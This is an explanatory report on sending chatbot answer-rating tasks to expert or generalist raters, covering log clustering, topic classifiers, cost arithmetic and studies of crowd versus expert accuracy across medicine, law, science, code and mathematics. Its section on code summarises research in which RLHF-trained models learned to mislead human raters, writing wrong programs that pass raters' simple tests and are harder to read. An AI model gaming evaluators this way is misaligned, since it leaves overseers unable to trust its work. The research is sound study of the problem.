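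Low-resource languages barely appear in these figures. OpenAI's chart of the fastest-growing languages, led by Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese, includes only those with at least a million active users. The documentation for the first version of Signals, OpenAI's public usage data, describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users. Even a language with one million users would therefore supply only about 100 messages to a sample of that size, perhaps five of them about health.

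Logs also miss the questions people gave up asking. A Hausa speaker who gets poor answers in Hausa may switch to English or stop using the chatbot, and the log then contains an English query or none. A developer who allots raters in proportion to current traffic will therefore assign the fewest raters to the languages its model handles worst. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Nigerian conversations do not fill this gap, because the paid participants came from an online crowdwork platform, which favours people already at ease online.

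Chatterji and colleagues also chose to exclude users under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. Excluding people who opted out matters little for routing, since a developer shouldn't send their messages to raters anyway. The absence of workplace accounts matters more. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage and omits Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use.

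*AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Microsoft's study of workplace use of the Copilot chat that comes with its office software, found that almost a quarter of all use was editing text and about 10% was general questions. Some editing needs a specialist. For example, when a user asks a chatbot to tighten a contract clause, someone has to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

### Grouping queries with k-means

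Finding the specialist queries in a log usually starts by using a language model to turn each query into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none of which has a simple meaning. The invented example below has two, which can stand for how medical a query is and how much it concerns programming. Warfarin is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting.

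| Query | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| What is a fever? | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Is my warfarin dose safe with this antibiotic? | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Why does my Python loop never end? | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| How do I join two SQL tables? | 0.0 | 0.8 |

An algorithm called k-means then groups the vectors. The developer chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm picks k starting points as centres. It assigns every query to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its queries, and repeats both steps until no query changes cluster.

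Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are the two medical queries. Both programming queries are slightly closer to the warfarin query than to the fever query, so they first join the warfarin query's cluster. The centre of that cluster moves to the average of its three members, (0.3, 0.6). The warfarin query is now 0.71 from its own centre but only 0.14 from the fever query, so it changes cluster. After that, no query changes cluster, and the algorithm has separated medicine from programming. The medical cluster contains both the fever query, which any adult could judge, and the warfarin query, which needs a pharmacist.

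Schneider and colleagues applied this method to LMSYS-Chat-1M. They kept only the English conversations and removed those that looked automated, such as those with a prompt that occurred almost 1,000 times, which left 295,000. They embedded the first 512 characters of each conversation's first message and chose 150 clusters. The dataset's creators had used 20 clusters on a sample of 100,000 conversations, which Schneider and colleagues found too coarse for so many kinds of use.

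With 20 clusters, the average one holds 5% of the log, which is about healthcare's share of all ChatGPT messages. Tenancy law would be unlikely to form its own cluster. With 150, the average cluster holds 0.7%, or about 2,000 conversations. More clusters take more checking. To name each cluster, the researchers gave GPT-4 the 10 messages closest to the centre and 20 random ones, then read all 30 themselves to make sure the topic was well defined, for a total of 4,500 messages. They added the random ones because the messages nearest the centre were often almost identical, even when the cluster as a whole was diverse.

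They then merged the clusters into broad groups for their analysis of toxic language. The largest group, knowledge questions, had 132,000 conversations and included health, mathematics, finance and space. A developer routing queries to raters would have to keep the narrow clusters to avoid losing this detail.

The method can misgroup queries that need a specialist. If a user pastes in a long lease or a page of code and puts the question at the end, a 512-character limit cuts off the question. A vector made from text alone also leaves out pictures, so a photograph of a rash with the words "what is this?" would not be grouped with medical queries. OpenAI reports that 7.8% of ChatGPT messages now involve creating, analysing or finding images and other media. K-means puts each query in exactly one cluster, so the malaria question in Hausa could be grouped with other Hausa queries or with other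 malaria queries, but not both.

Language models can also create the groups. Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025), in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, had GPT-4o summarise 182,330 WildChat conversations and then used a model to derive 28 topics and 455 subtopics from the summaries. A conversation could belong to several. LMArena's *Arena Explorer* likewise arranges prompts in a hierarchy, so a developer could set a broad rule for one branch and a stricter rule for part of it.

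### Sorting queries into a fixed list

A developer can instead write the list of subjects in advance and have a model assign each query to one of them. Chatterji and colleagues used 24 categories, each with a definition and a few examples. The model chose the category that best fit a user's latest message. It also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" is meaningless without context.

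The categories in a fixed list mean the same thing every month, whereas clusters can change whenever someone reruns the algorithm on new data. The developer can also match each category to a pool of raters from the start. But the developer can't use the list to discover a subject that its author left out. In OpenAI's scheme, a question about a tenancy dispute would probably count as how-to advice, along with questions about flat tyres and screensavers.

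Usage categories may not match raters' qualifications. OpenAI's examples of mathematical calculation include both dividing 400,000 by 23 and finding an integral, while a request to explain derivatives and integrals belongs under tutoring. The health category includes advice on doing one's eyebrows, but a question about breakthroughs in cancer research goes under specific information. The public Signals data are even coarser. In the first version, health is part of "practical guidance" and mathematics is grouped with programming.

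People do not agree very well on what a message is about either. When three annotators sorted 149 WildChat messages into OpenAI's broader topic groups, the average kappa between two of them was 0.47. The model's kappa against their most common choice was 0.56. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the most common choice is less affected by individual mistakes. Zhang, Kim and Deng found similar values for their topics, 0.58 between people and 0.62 between people and the model. Better software will not eliminate these errors, because many messages have no single correct topic.

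Roy Chowdhury and Garimella combined the two approaches. They used clustering to find the health conversations, so they did not have to classify all 202,590, and then had a model assign each health message to one of 12 intents, such as symptom questions, fitness coaching and medical paperwork. Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2026) had developed the intents in a Microsoft study of more than 500,000 Copilot health conversations. One of the researchers labelled 100 messages without seeing the model's choices and agreed with it on 82%. This looks like the most practical design for routing, since clustering can find subjects that nobody listed, and the rules about who rates what can be based on the fixed intents.

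### Topic, difficulty and who is asking

The 12 intents are useful because a question's subject is a poor guide to the knowledge a rater needs. In the four-country data, general health information was the most common intent in every country, at 28% to 49% of health conversations. Questions about symptoms and about managing a condition together made up roughly a third. In Microsoft's logs, nearly one in five health conversations concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions.

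The answers also differed in risk. A Gemini model rated 33% to 48% of the symptom and condition conversations as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general information. No clinician checked these ratings, so the exact percentages should be given little weight, but the gap is wide enough to justify sending the two kinds of conversation to different raters.

Even the intent can be misleading when it comes from a single conversation. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the judge rate the same answers again with a profile of health details from the user's earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice had been rated among the safest but became among the riskiest, because an exercise plan that suits most people can injure someone recovering from surgery. A router given only the current query would send that plan to a generalist, who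 would have no reason to object to it.

LMArena has tried to measure difficulty separately from subject. Its older label, "hard", applies to prompts that meet at least six of seven criteria, including domain knowledge, complexity and technical accuracy. About a third of all prompts qualify. For the newer label, "expert", the model DeepSeek-v3 classifies prompts using instructions that LMArena tuned and checked on a subset of the data. The classification is based only on the user's prompt and whether its reasoning and framing are typical of an expert in the field. The expert label applies to 5.5% of prompts, and 3.8% of all prompts are both expert and hard. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns each prompt to any number of 23 occupational fields, or to none.

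The expert label describes the person asking rather than how hard the answer is to judge, so a developer who combines the two labels to get a field and a level may still not know which prompts need a specialist rater. LMArena's examples of prompts that are hard but not expert include a plainly worded request to explain how to enforce an adjudication order in India. A generalist could not tell whether the answer was right. The expert prompts include a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard result that a rater could check in any textbook on the subject.

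This matters because non-experts ask most of the specialist questions. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, matched more than 580,000 prompts to the job titles on users' résumés. Health professionals asked only 11% of the health questions, and legal professionals only 3.7% of the legal ones. The users were contributors to Scale AI, the rater vendor, so they are not a sample of the public, but only a very large bias could reverse those proportions.

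When professionals ask about their own field, their questions are harder. Gu and colleagues classed 61% of medical professionals' health prompts and 51% of legal professionals' legal prompts as highly difficult. Professionals also ask about different things than other users do. They sent 24% of the prompts about surgery but only 3.5% of those about diagnosing and treating pain. A router trained to recognise expert language would send a surgeon's question to another surgeon and a layperson's question about chest pain to a generalist, although the surgeon who asked could have spotted a bad answer without help.

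The user's occupation is no better as a shortcut for routing questions. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found that 16.8% of messages in a sample from ChatGPT Business accounts concerned tasks from another occupation, compared with 21.8% that concerned the user's own.

A router should therefore estimate what someone needs to know to tell a good answer from a bad one, which none of these classifiers does directly. Having both answers would help, since different doses are a clear sign that a pharmacist should look, but LMArena assigns its labels without using the answers. Text embeddings are not a substitute, as they are also poor at predicting where experts will disagree.

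### A worked example: 100,000 queries

Suppose a developer samples 100,000 queries from a log like ChatGPT's. Health accounts for 5% of them, code for 4% and mathematics for 3%, close to OpenAI's figures. Law accounts for 2%, which is a guess. Suppose also that 30% of the health queries need a specialist, in line with the share of symptom and condition questions in the four-country data. Half of the law and code queries are assumed to need one, and a fifth of the mathematics queries, since much of that category is arithmetic.

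On these assumptions, 14,000 queries fall within the four subjects, but only 5,100 need a specialist. If the developer routed queries by topic alone, it would collect almost three times as many expert labels as necessary.

If the router sends 10% of queries to the wrong place, the effect depends on which queries they are. In the milder case, it identifies the subject correctly but gets the level wrong, so errors occur only among the 14,000. In the worse case, it misroutes 10% of the whole log, and the misrouted generalist queries reach the specialist pools in proportion to each pool's correct size.

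| Pool | Queries on the subject | Need a specialist | Received: errors within subjects | Received: errors across the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5,000 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 4,140 |
| Law | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,760 |
| Code | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,520 |
| Mathematics | 3,000 | 600 | 780 | 1,660 |
| Total | 14,000 | 5,100 | 5,480 | 14,080 |

In both cases, 510 queries that need a specialist go to generalists. At the accuracies assumed earlier, 60% for generalists and 85% for experts, this adds about 128 wrong labels. The developer may not be able to detect the misrouting from the size of each queue. In the milder case, the law pool still receives exactly 1,000 queries, because 100 easy ones have replaced 100 that needed a lawyer.

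The worse case is expensive because ordinary queries vastly outnumber specialist ones. Ten per cent of the 94,900 ordinary queries is 9,490, so two thirds of the queries specialists receive are ordinary. At the earlier prices of 10 units and 1, these unnecessary expert labels add about 85,000 units to the bill. With perfect routing, all the expert labels together would have cost 51,000.

Real classifiers miss some relevant prompts and wrongly flag others. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the newer of two classifiers for mathematics prompts labelled 97% of all prompts correctly, but it missed 10% of the mathematics prompts, and 17% of those it labelled as mathematics were something else. The equivalent classifier for hard prompts missed 40% of hard prompts. These figures measure agreement with a vote among models, so the error against human judgment could be larger. An error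 rate of 10% looks achievable when classifying prompts by subject but optimistic when classifying them by difficulty.

Language divides the pools further. Suppose half of the queries are in English, 45% are in other languages with plenty of raters, and 5% are spread evenly over 50 low-resource languages, with the same mix of subjects in each. Of the 1,500 health queries that need a specialist, 750 are in English, 675 are in the other languages with plenty of raters, and 75 are in the low-resource languages. For each of those 50 languages, such as Hausa, the developer would need to find a clinician who speaks it to handle only one or two queries.

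The developer can choose which kind of error to risk. Suppose the router estimates a probability p that a query needs a specialist, and that the two kinds of rater are equally accurate when it doesn't. Sending the query to an expert costs 9 extra units and raises accuracy by 25 percentage points only if the need is real, so it is worthwhile when

p × 0.25 × value of a correct label > 9

If a correct label is worth 100 units, the router should choose the expert whenever p is above 36%. For a drug-dosing query where a correct label is worth 360 units, the threshold falls to 10%. Specialists can also hand back easy queries, while generalists may not realise that a query is hard.

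## Side-by-side tests: generalists and experts rating the same answers

The calculations so far assume that a generalist picks the better answer to a specialist query 60% of the time and an expert 85% of the time. Measuring those rates requires both groups of raters and an answer key, but most studies lack the key or one of the groups.

### Crowdworkers and experts on MultiPref

MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six chatbots. Two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts rated each pair on a five-point scale. In *Hybrid preferences*, Miranda (2024) explains that Ai2 built the dataset to learn which pairs need a human rater and which a language model can label. Its creators assumed that raters within each group were interchangeable and left others to check this, which Jha did in 2026.

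The assumption was wrong, since the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. With only two raters in a group, a disagreement leaves no majority, so Jha's main results cover the 2,885 pairs on which both groups were unanimous. Crowdworkers and experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these, or about 680 pairs. They chose opposite winners on about 265 pairs (9.2% of the 2,885). On the rest of the 680, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

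The reversal rate for the whole dataset is 2.5% if a split within a group counts as a tie, and 29.8% if a split between A and B counts as a vote for A. The higher figure comes largely from the second rule, which turns a split between two experts into a vote for A even when both crowdworkers chose B. The 9.2% figure avoids this problem, but it covers just over a quarter of the pairs, probably the easier ones.

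MultiPref has no answer key, so nobody knows how many of the 265 reversals are crowdworkers' mistakes, but two findings suggest that many are not. Zhang and colleagues traced few of the MultiPref disputes they read to errors in the answers, while differences in length played a part in 38%. Jha ran the same analysis on MT-Bench, a smaller dataset in which the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts had rated the same answers. On 246 comparable items, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups were supposed to be well qualified, yet they reversed each other about as often as crowdworkers and experts did on MultiPref (9.2%). The comparison is loose because the tasks and chatbots were different, but it suggests that the use of generalists may not explain all of MultiPref's reversals.

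### Why the ranking stayed the same

Both groups of MultiPref raters ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Replacing the experts' labels with the crowd's changed the chatbots' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The two groups picked different winners in some comparisons, but each chatbot's win rate covers about 3,500 comparisons on average, so its gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

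Two neighbouring chatbots swap places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Most of the gaps were 2.5 points or more. The smallest was 0.8 points, and Jha estimates that this pair had a 38% chance of swapping. On a ranking of six chatbots, a change of pool would move at least one of them about 28% of the time. With ten chatbots spread over the same range, this rises to 86%, and with twenty a change is almost certain. The unchanged order is therefore weak evidence that larger rankings would stay the same.

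This cancelling helps a reward model much less. Suppose two chatbots answer 1,000 dosing questions, and on 100 of them the crowdworkers prefer an answer with the wrong dose because it is better written. If each chatbot wrote 50 of those answers, the rating mistakes leave both win rates unchanged, because each chatbot gains 50 wins it didn't deserve and loses 50 that it did. But the reward model learns from the content of the answers, regardless of which chatbot wrote them, so all 100 labels train it to score good writing above a correct dose.

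An ordinary reward model also won't show which pairs raters disagreed on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels, then compared its scores on disputed and undisputed pairs. Given one of each, the model scored the two answers in the disputed pair closer together only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A model they trained to predict the spread of opinions as well as the average identified the disputed pair 62% of the time. Training such a model requires each rater's label, and some public datasets publish only the combined result.

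### Medicine: accurate and inaccurate answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used physicians' ratings as an approximate answer key. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers then chose 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 by doctors. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten randomly chosen answers without knowing who had written them.

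| Answer | Readers who judged it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | How well readers understood it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| AI, inaccurate | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

Readers accepted nearly all the inaccurate answers, at least as often as they accepted the doctors' own. They judged one answer at a time, but their figures give a rough idea of how they would do on preference labels. Suppose a reader compares an accurate answer with an inaccurate one by judging each separately, and tosses a coin if both seem valid or both seem invalid. The reader accepts only the accurate answer 12% of the time (0.95 × 0.13), accepts only the inaccurate one 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.87), and guesses on the rest. The reader is therefore right 54% of the time, somewhat worse than the 60% assumed for generalists. Even if their errors were independent,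 it would take well over 100 such readers to match one expert who is right 85% of the time.

The answer key is not fully reliable. Three "maybe" votes and one "yes" were enough to class an answer as inaccurate, so some answers in that group may have contained no definite error. The physicians also knew that they were rating AI answers. When three of them later rated the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, they scored the AI lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without being told who wrote them and found no significant difference. Some of the 87% may therefore be readers accepting answers that a physician would also have accepted without knowing they came from AI. Developers who use experts should hide the source of every answer from them.

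Readers may have liked the AI answers because they were more polished. Length does not explain the preference, since all three groups of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words, and they did not differ significantly on a standard measure of readability. In the printed examples, the AI answers are in tidy sentences, while one doctor's advice on taping the fingers to prevent injury has several typos. But that doctor also explained what can go wrong if the tape rolls up, which the AI answer left out.

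In interviews for *Between Knowledge and Care* (2025), a study of AI advice on type 2 diabetes, physicians said that unsafe answers seldom contained false facts. More often, an answer was unsafe because it presented the pros and cons of each option evenly, without making clear which option a particular patient should avoid or when to see a doctor. Several also warned that clear language is not neutral. A generalist who checked every statement in an evenly balanced answer like this would find them all true and could still miss the danger.

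### Law: preference without an answer key

For law, the evidence covers which advice lay people prefer, but not whether they are right. For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) prepared 18 questions on UK traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from an online forum. ChatGPT and lawyers who specialised in those fields answered them. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

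When 50 people did this without knowing the source, they gave the model's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. The researchers repeated the test with 78 new people and got 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people, who knew the source, rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the lawyers' advice from the model's better than chance. The people who didn't know the source therefore preferred the model's advice even though it was recognisably different.

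All of these gaps are small, and preferring the model would not be a mistake if its advice were better. The experiments measured only willingness to act on the advice and ability to identify its source, not the quality of the advice. Some of the published examples show what a lay rater would have to notice. In one, a council has refused permission for a metal fence. Both answers cite legislation and sound like legal advice, but ChatGPT advised the user to comply, while the lawyer explained that a fence of permitted height doesn't normally need planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, a user who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

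In another example, a landlord agreed in conversation to a tenant's dog but now points to a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT answered that spoken consent might count as a change to the contract if there was evidence of it. The lawyer added that this argument may fail if the lease says that changes must be in writing, and cited a Supreme Court ruling on such clauses. A generalist could easily prefer ChatGPT's shorter, more encouraging answer, because only someone who already knows to look for the missing point would notice it.

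### Science: how much an afternoon of searching helps

GPQA, a 2023 set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a demanding test of whether careful generalists can make up for missing knowledge by looking things up. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised. Highly educated people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

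Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. Assuming people either know the answer or guess, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. On pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the non-experts would then be right 56% of the time and the experts 77%. Both figures are a little below the 60% and 85% in the earlier calculations, but the gap is about the same.

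The comparison exaggerates the gap for ordinary queries. GPQA paid question writers bonuses for questions that experts could answer and outsiders could not, and chatbot users don't choose their questions that way. The result is more useful as evidence that, for the hardest queries, giving a generalist a search engine and half an hour does not replace sending the query to an expert.

Even expert raters may have to be chosen carefully. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired four computer scientists and a mathematician to judge long AI reports on research questions. In one condition, the computer scientists picked questions in or near their field. In another, all five wrote questions on a subject they knew intimately, usually from their own research, and judged the answers.

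The researchers compared these judgments with a language model's scores for the same reports. The raters' preferences matched the model's overall scores on 65.0% of pairs in the first condition and 57.3% in the second. In a follow-up, raters reviewed cases where they and the model disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. They kept their own answer about equally often in both conditions. When they didn't keep it, they tended to accept the model's answer as correct if the question was only near their field, but more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion if the question was on their own subject.

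This result is suggestive at best, because the two conditions used different questions, 20 in one and 25 in the other, and there was no answer key. But it fits the worry that in a broad pool, a rater with a computer science degree may still defer to a confident answer about an unfamiliar part of the field, just as a generalist would. Raters with such specific expertise are also expensive, since comparing three reports took them 45 to 50 minutes even when they gave only an overall ranking.

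### Long answers: what each pool pays attention to

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked what raters base their choices on. They hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and economics, to choose the better of two paragraph-length answers and explain each choice. The experts took 15 to 30 minutes per question. The researchers then counted the reasons in 50 of these explanations and in 50 that crowdworkers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project.

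Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor for experts 12 times and for crowdworkers six times. Crowdworkers were much more likely than experts to choose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details. The two groups gave equal weight to how easy an answer was to follow, which was the most common deciding factor for both.

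In one example, an expert rejected an answer about whether the body absorbs blood clots because it implied that blood thinners break clots down, which they don't. On a question about baldness, an expert preferred the answer that covered both hormonal and environmental causes, but pointed out that neither answer mentioned genetics. WebGPT's crowdworkers could check whether a source document supported a sentence, which helps catch invented facts but not a missing cause or a misleading emphasis.

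The two groups rated different questions, so these counts can't show whether they would have chosen different answers to the same question. Explanations were optional for crowdworkers, and the experts' were about three times as long, which left room for more reasons. This probably inflates the difference in how often each group mentioned accuracy, but it doesn't explain why crowdworkers cited conciseness and specific detail more often.

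### Code: experienced raters who approve wrong programs

Programming answers can be checked most reliably, because one can run the code. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed them all. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. In a second task, which required no specialist knowledge, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them.

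The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one that imitated careful judgments of such arguments and one they had trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). For programming, they had too few human labels to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This matched how the students worked, since in a trial they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

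| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | All judgments wrong before | All judgments wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Reading, reward for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

RLHF hardly improved the models at either task, but raters approved their work more often afterwards. On programming, the approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. The students checked the later programs no less carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing a few more tests, but the errors had become harder to catch. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test that a student wrote. Afterwards, many wrong programs passed all three to five of a student's tests. They were also harder to read,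 with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the students had to rely on tests instead of following the reasoning.

In the first reading experiment, people's final choice between two options was wrong 58.5% of the time. When raters do worse than a coin toss, as they did here, collecting more votes makes the combined label worse. Three minutes was too short for them to check an argument against a text of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), though they had no special disadvantage in knowledge.

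The study offers mixed evidence for routing queries to experts. The students were people a developer might put in a code pool, and they approved three in ten of the wrong programs the model wrote before any RLHF. Experience in the language didn't prevent these mistakes, and more time or better tests might have helped more than a better credential. But Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, which they list as a limitation, so professional engineers might have caught much more. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the reward for programming was a stand-in for human judgment. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often. That suggests the problem was the labels rather than RLHF itself, which is a good argument for paying for accurate labels.

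### Mathematics: a gap in the evidence

No published study seems to have tested how often raters without mathematical training miss errors in a chatbot's proof. Research on models' mistakes suggests they would miss them often, because models usually present failed proofs as successful. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a test on that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, models almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved one. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. Only 114 of them included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3. A rater who accepted every proof without such an admission would have accepted at least 93% of the wrong ones. These models were from early 2025, and current ones are much better at mathematics, but raters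 still need to be able to spot the errors that remain.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), which compared human experts with language models as graders of university-level proofs, gives an example of how small such an error can look. A proof about a graph (a set of points joined by lines) failed to state that the graph was connected, meaning that one can get from any point to any other. The result depends on that condition. The human expert gave the proof half marks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9 out of 1 and praised its structure. A human generalist would be even less likely to notice the omission, because the proof contains no false sentence.

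### What raters fall back on

Raters who can't check the substance of an answer still have to give a label, so they use what they can see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to make some versions confident and others hesitant. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, another gave it an overall score, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers carefully annotated 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

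Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found. The shortfall was larger for confident texts and smaller for hesitant ones. The hesitant texts contained fewer factual errors than the normal versions, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet crowdworkers thought they contained more. Training a chatbot on those labels would teach it to favor sounding confident over being correct.

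Overall scores followed the same pattern. A text's score had a correlation of 0.68 with its assertiveness (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.53 with the complexity of its language. This doesn't prove that confidence causes high scores, since better texts may sound more confident. But in a statistical model of which errors lowered the overall score, refusals to answer, which take a second to spot, had the largest effect, while factual errors, which may take several minutes to spot, had little.

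One flaw can also lower a rater's scores on other criteria. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts independently of the request. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem among people who assessed several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluency, structure and plausible-looking citations, and accepted wrong answers that were well formed. Asking raters to score accuracy and style separately will therefore not reliably produce two separate judgments.

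This habit is not limited to people without credentials. The "experts" in the study by Hosking and colleagues were the researchers themselves, who had no special training in product descriptions or most of the other subjects but did have time and a reason to be careful. On such everyday material, a developer might close much of the gap by paying generalists to check more slowly. On material like the GPQA questions, slow checking stops working, and a rater can judge an answer only by how it sounds. Language models used as raters may have a related weakness, since the three that Jha tested on MultiPref all agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts.

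### When crowds match experts

Crowds sometimes match specialists, even in medicine. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (Duggan et al., 2023) tested this on short lung ultrasound recordings. Users of a game-like app sorted the recordings into three categories based on B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs. On 198 test recordings, the crowd's combined labels agreed with a reference standard from six experts 87.9% of the time. Individual experts agreed with it 85.0% of the time on average, so replacing a typical expert with the crowd would not have lowered agreement.

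Several features of that task made this possible. Everything a rater needed was in the recording, and there were only three possible labels. The app could use other recordings, already labelled by experts, to teach its users what to look for and to identify the users who were good at it. Each judgment was also quick and cheap, so the researchers could collect dozens per recording.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers assessed the same supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where the experts' typical verdict was that a reply was dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it showed understanding or validated the other person's feelings. No two experts split in that way. There is no answer key for dismissiveness, but the experts' consistency suggests that they shared a standard some of the crowdworkers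 didn't know.

Averaging several lay ratings brings them closer to that standard. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay people scored AI replies on how far each one soothed the user, offered a new way of seeing the problem (reframing) or endorsed the user's view.

| Quality | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between two lay raters | Agreement between the lay average and the expert average |
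|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The lay column uses a different statistic from the other two, but 1 means perfect agreement in all three. Two lay raters hardly agree with each other, but the lay group's average agrees fairly well with the experts' ratings. On endorsement, the lay average was about as close to the experts' average as one expert was to another. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the lay group did, because averages are less noisy than individual scores.

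More lay raters would make the average steadier without necessarily making it right. With an agreement of 0.27 between individuals, a standard formula puts the reliability of a ten-person average at 0.79:

(10 × 0.27) / (1 + 9 × 0.27) = 0.79

This means a second group of ten would give much the same scores as the first. If both groups mistake politeness for warmth, they will do so equally, and their agreement with experts will level off well below 1.

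Raters of open-ended chatbot answers lack most of what helped the ultrasound crowd. A reply about gabapentin may contain ten claims, and the rater has to weigh them against one another and against anything the reply left out. The fact needed to judge the reply is often not on the screen. Practice questions with known answers can teach a rater to recognise a B-line in any lung, but learning the right dose for one drug doesn't teach a rater the right dose for another. Test questions can still identify reliable raters, provided that experts write enough of them for every cluster.

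Rewarding accuracy alone does not make up for a rater's lack of expertise. Wen and colleagues paid their programmers $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, yet the programmers still approved nearly half of the wrong programs from the model after RLHF. A developer who wants to use a crowd on specialist queries would do better to change the task. For example, an expert could list once what any safe answer about gabapentin and weak kidneys must contain, and generalists could then check hundreds of answers against that list. This turns an open question into something closer to the ultrasound task, with a few fixed labels and the relevant knowledge in front of the rater. The list would cover only the problems the expert foresaw, so an unusual patient or an unexpected kind of error would still need a pharmacist.

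## Rating in languages with few available raters

A developer could translate a pharmacist's gabapentin checklist into Hausa, but someone who reads Hausa would still have to apply it. That rater would also have to judge things the checklist doesn't cover, such as whether a mother in northern Nigeria would understand the answer. HelpSteer3-Preference avoids most of this difficulty by covering only 13 widely used languages. In other languages, developers must first find raters.

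### What the rater judges besides the content

Models sometimes answer in the wrong language, which makes even a correct answer useless. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked one leading model and five small ones that run on ordinary computers medical questions in Hausa. One of the small models, Llama 3.1, gave a substantial minority of its answers in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Script matters too, because Hausa is written in both Latin and Arabic alphabets and not everyone reads both.

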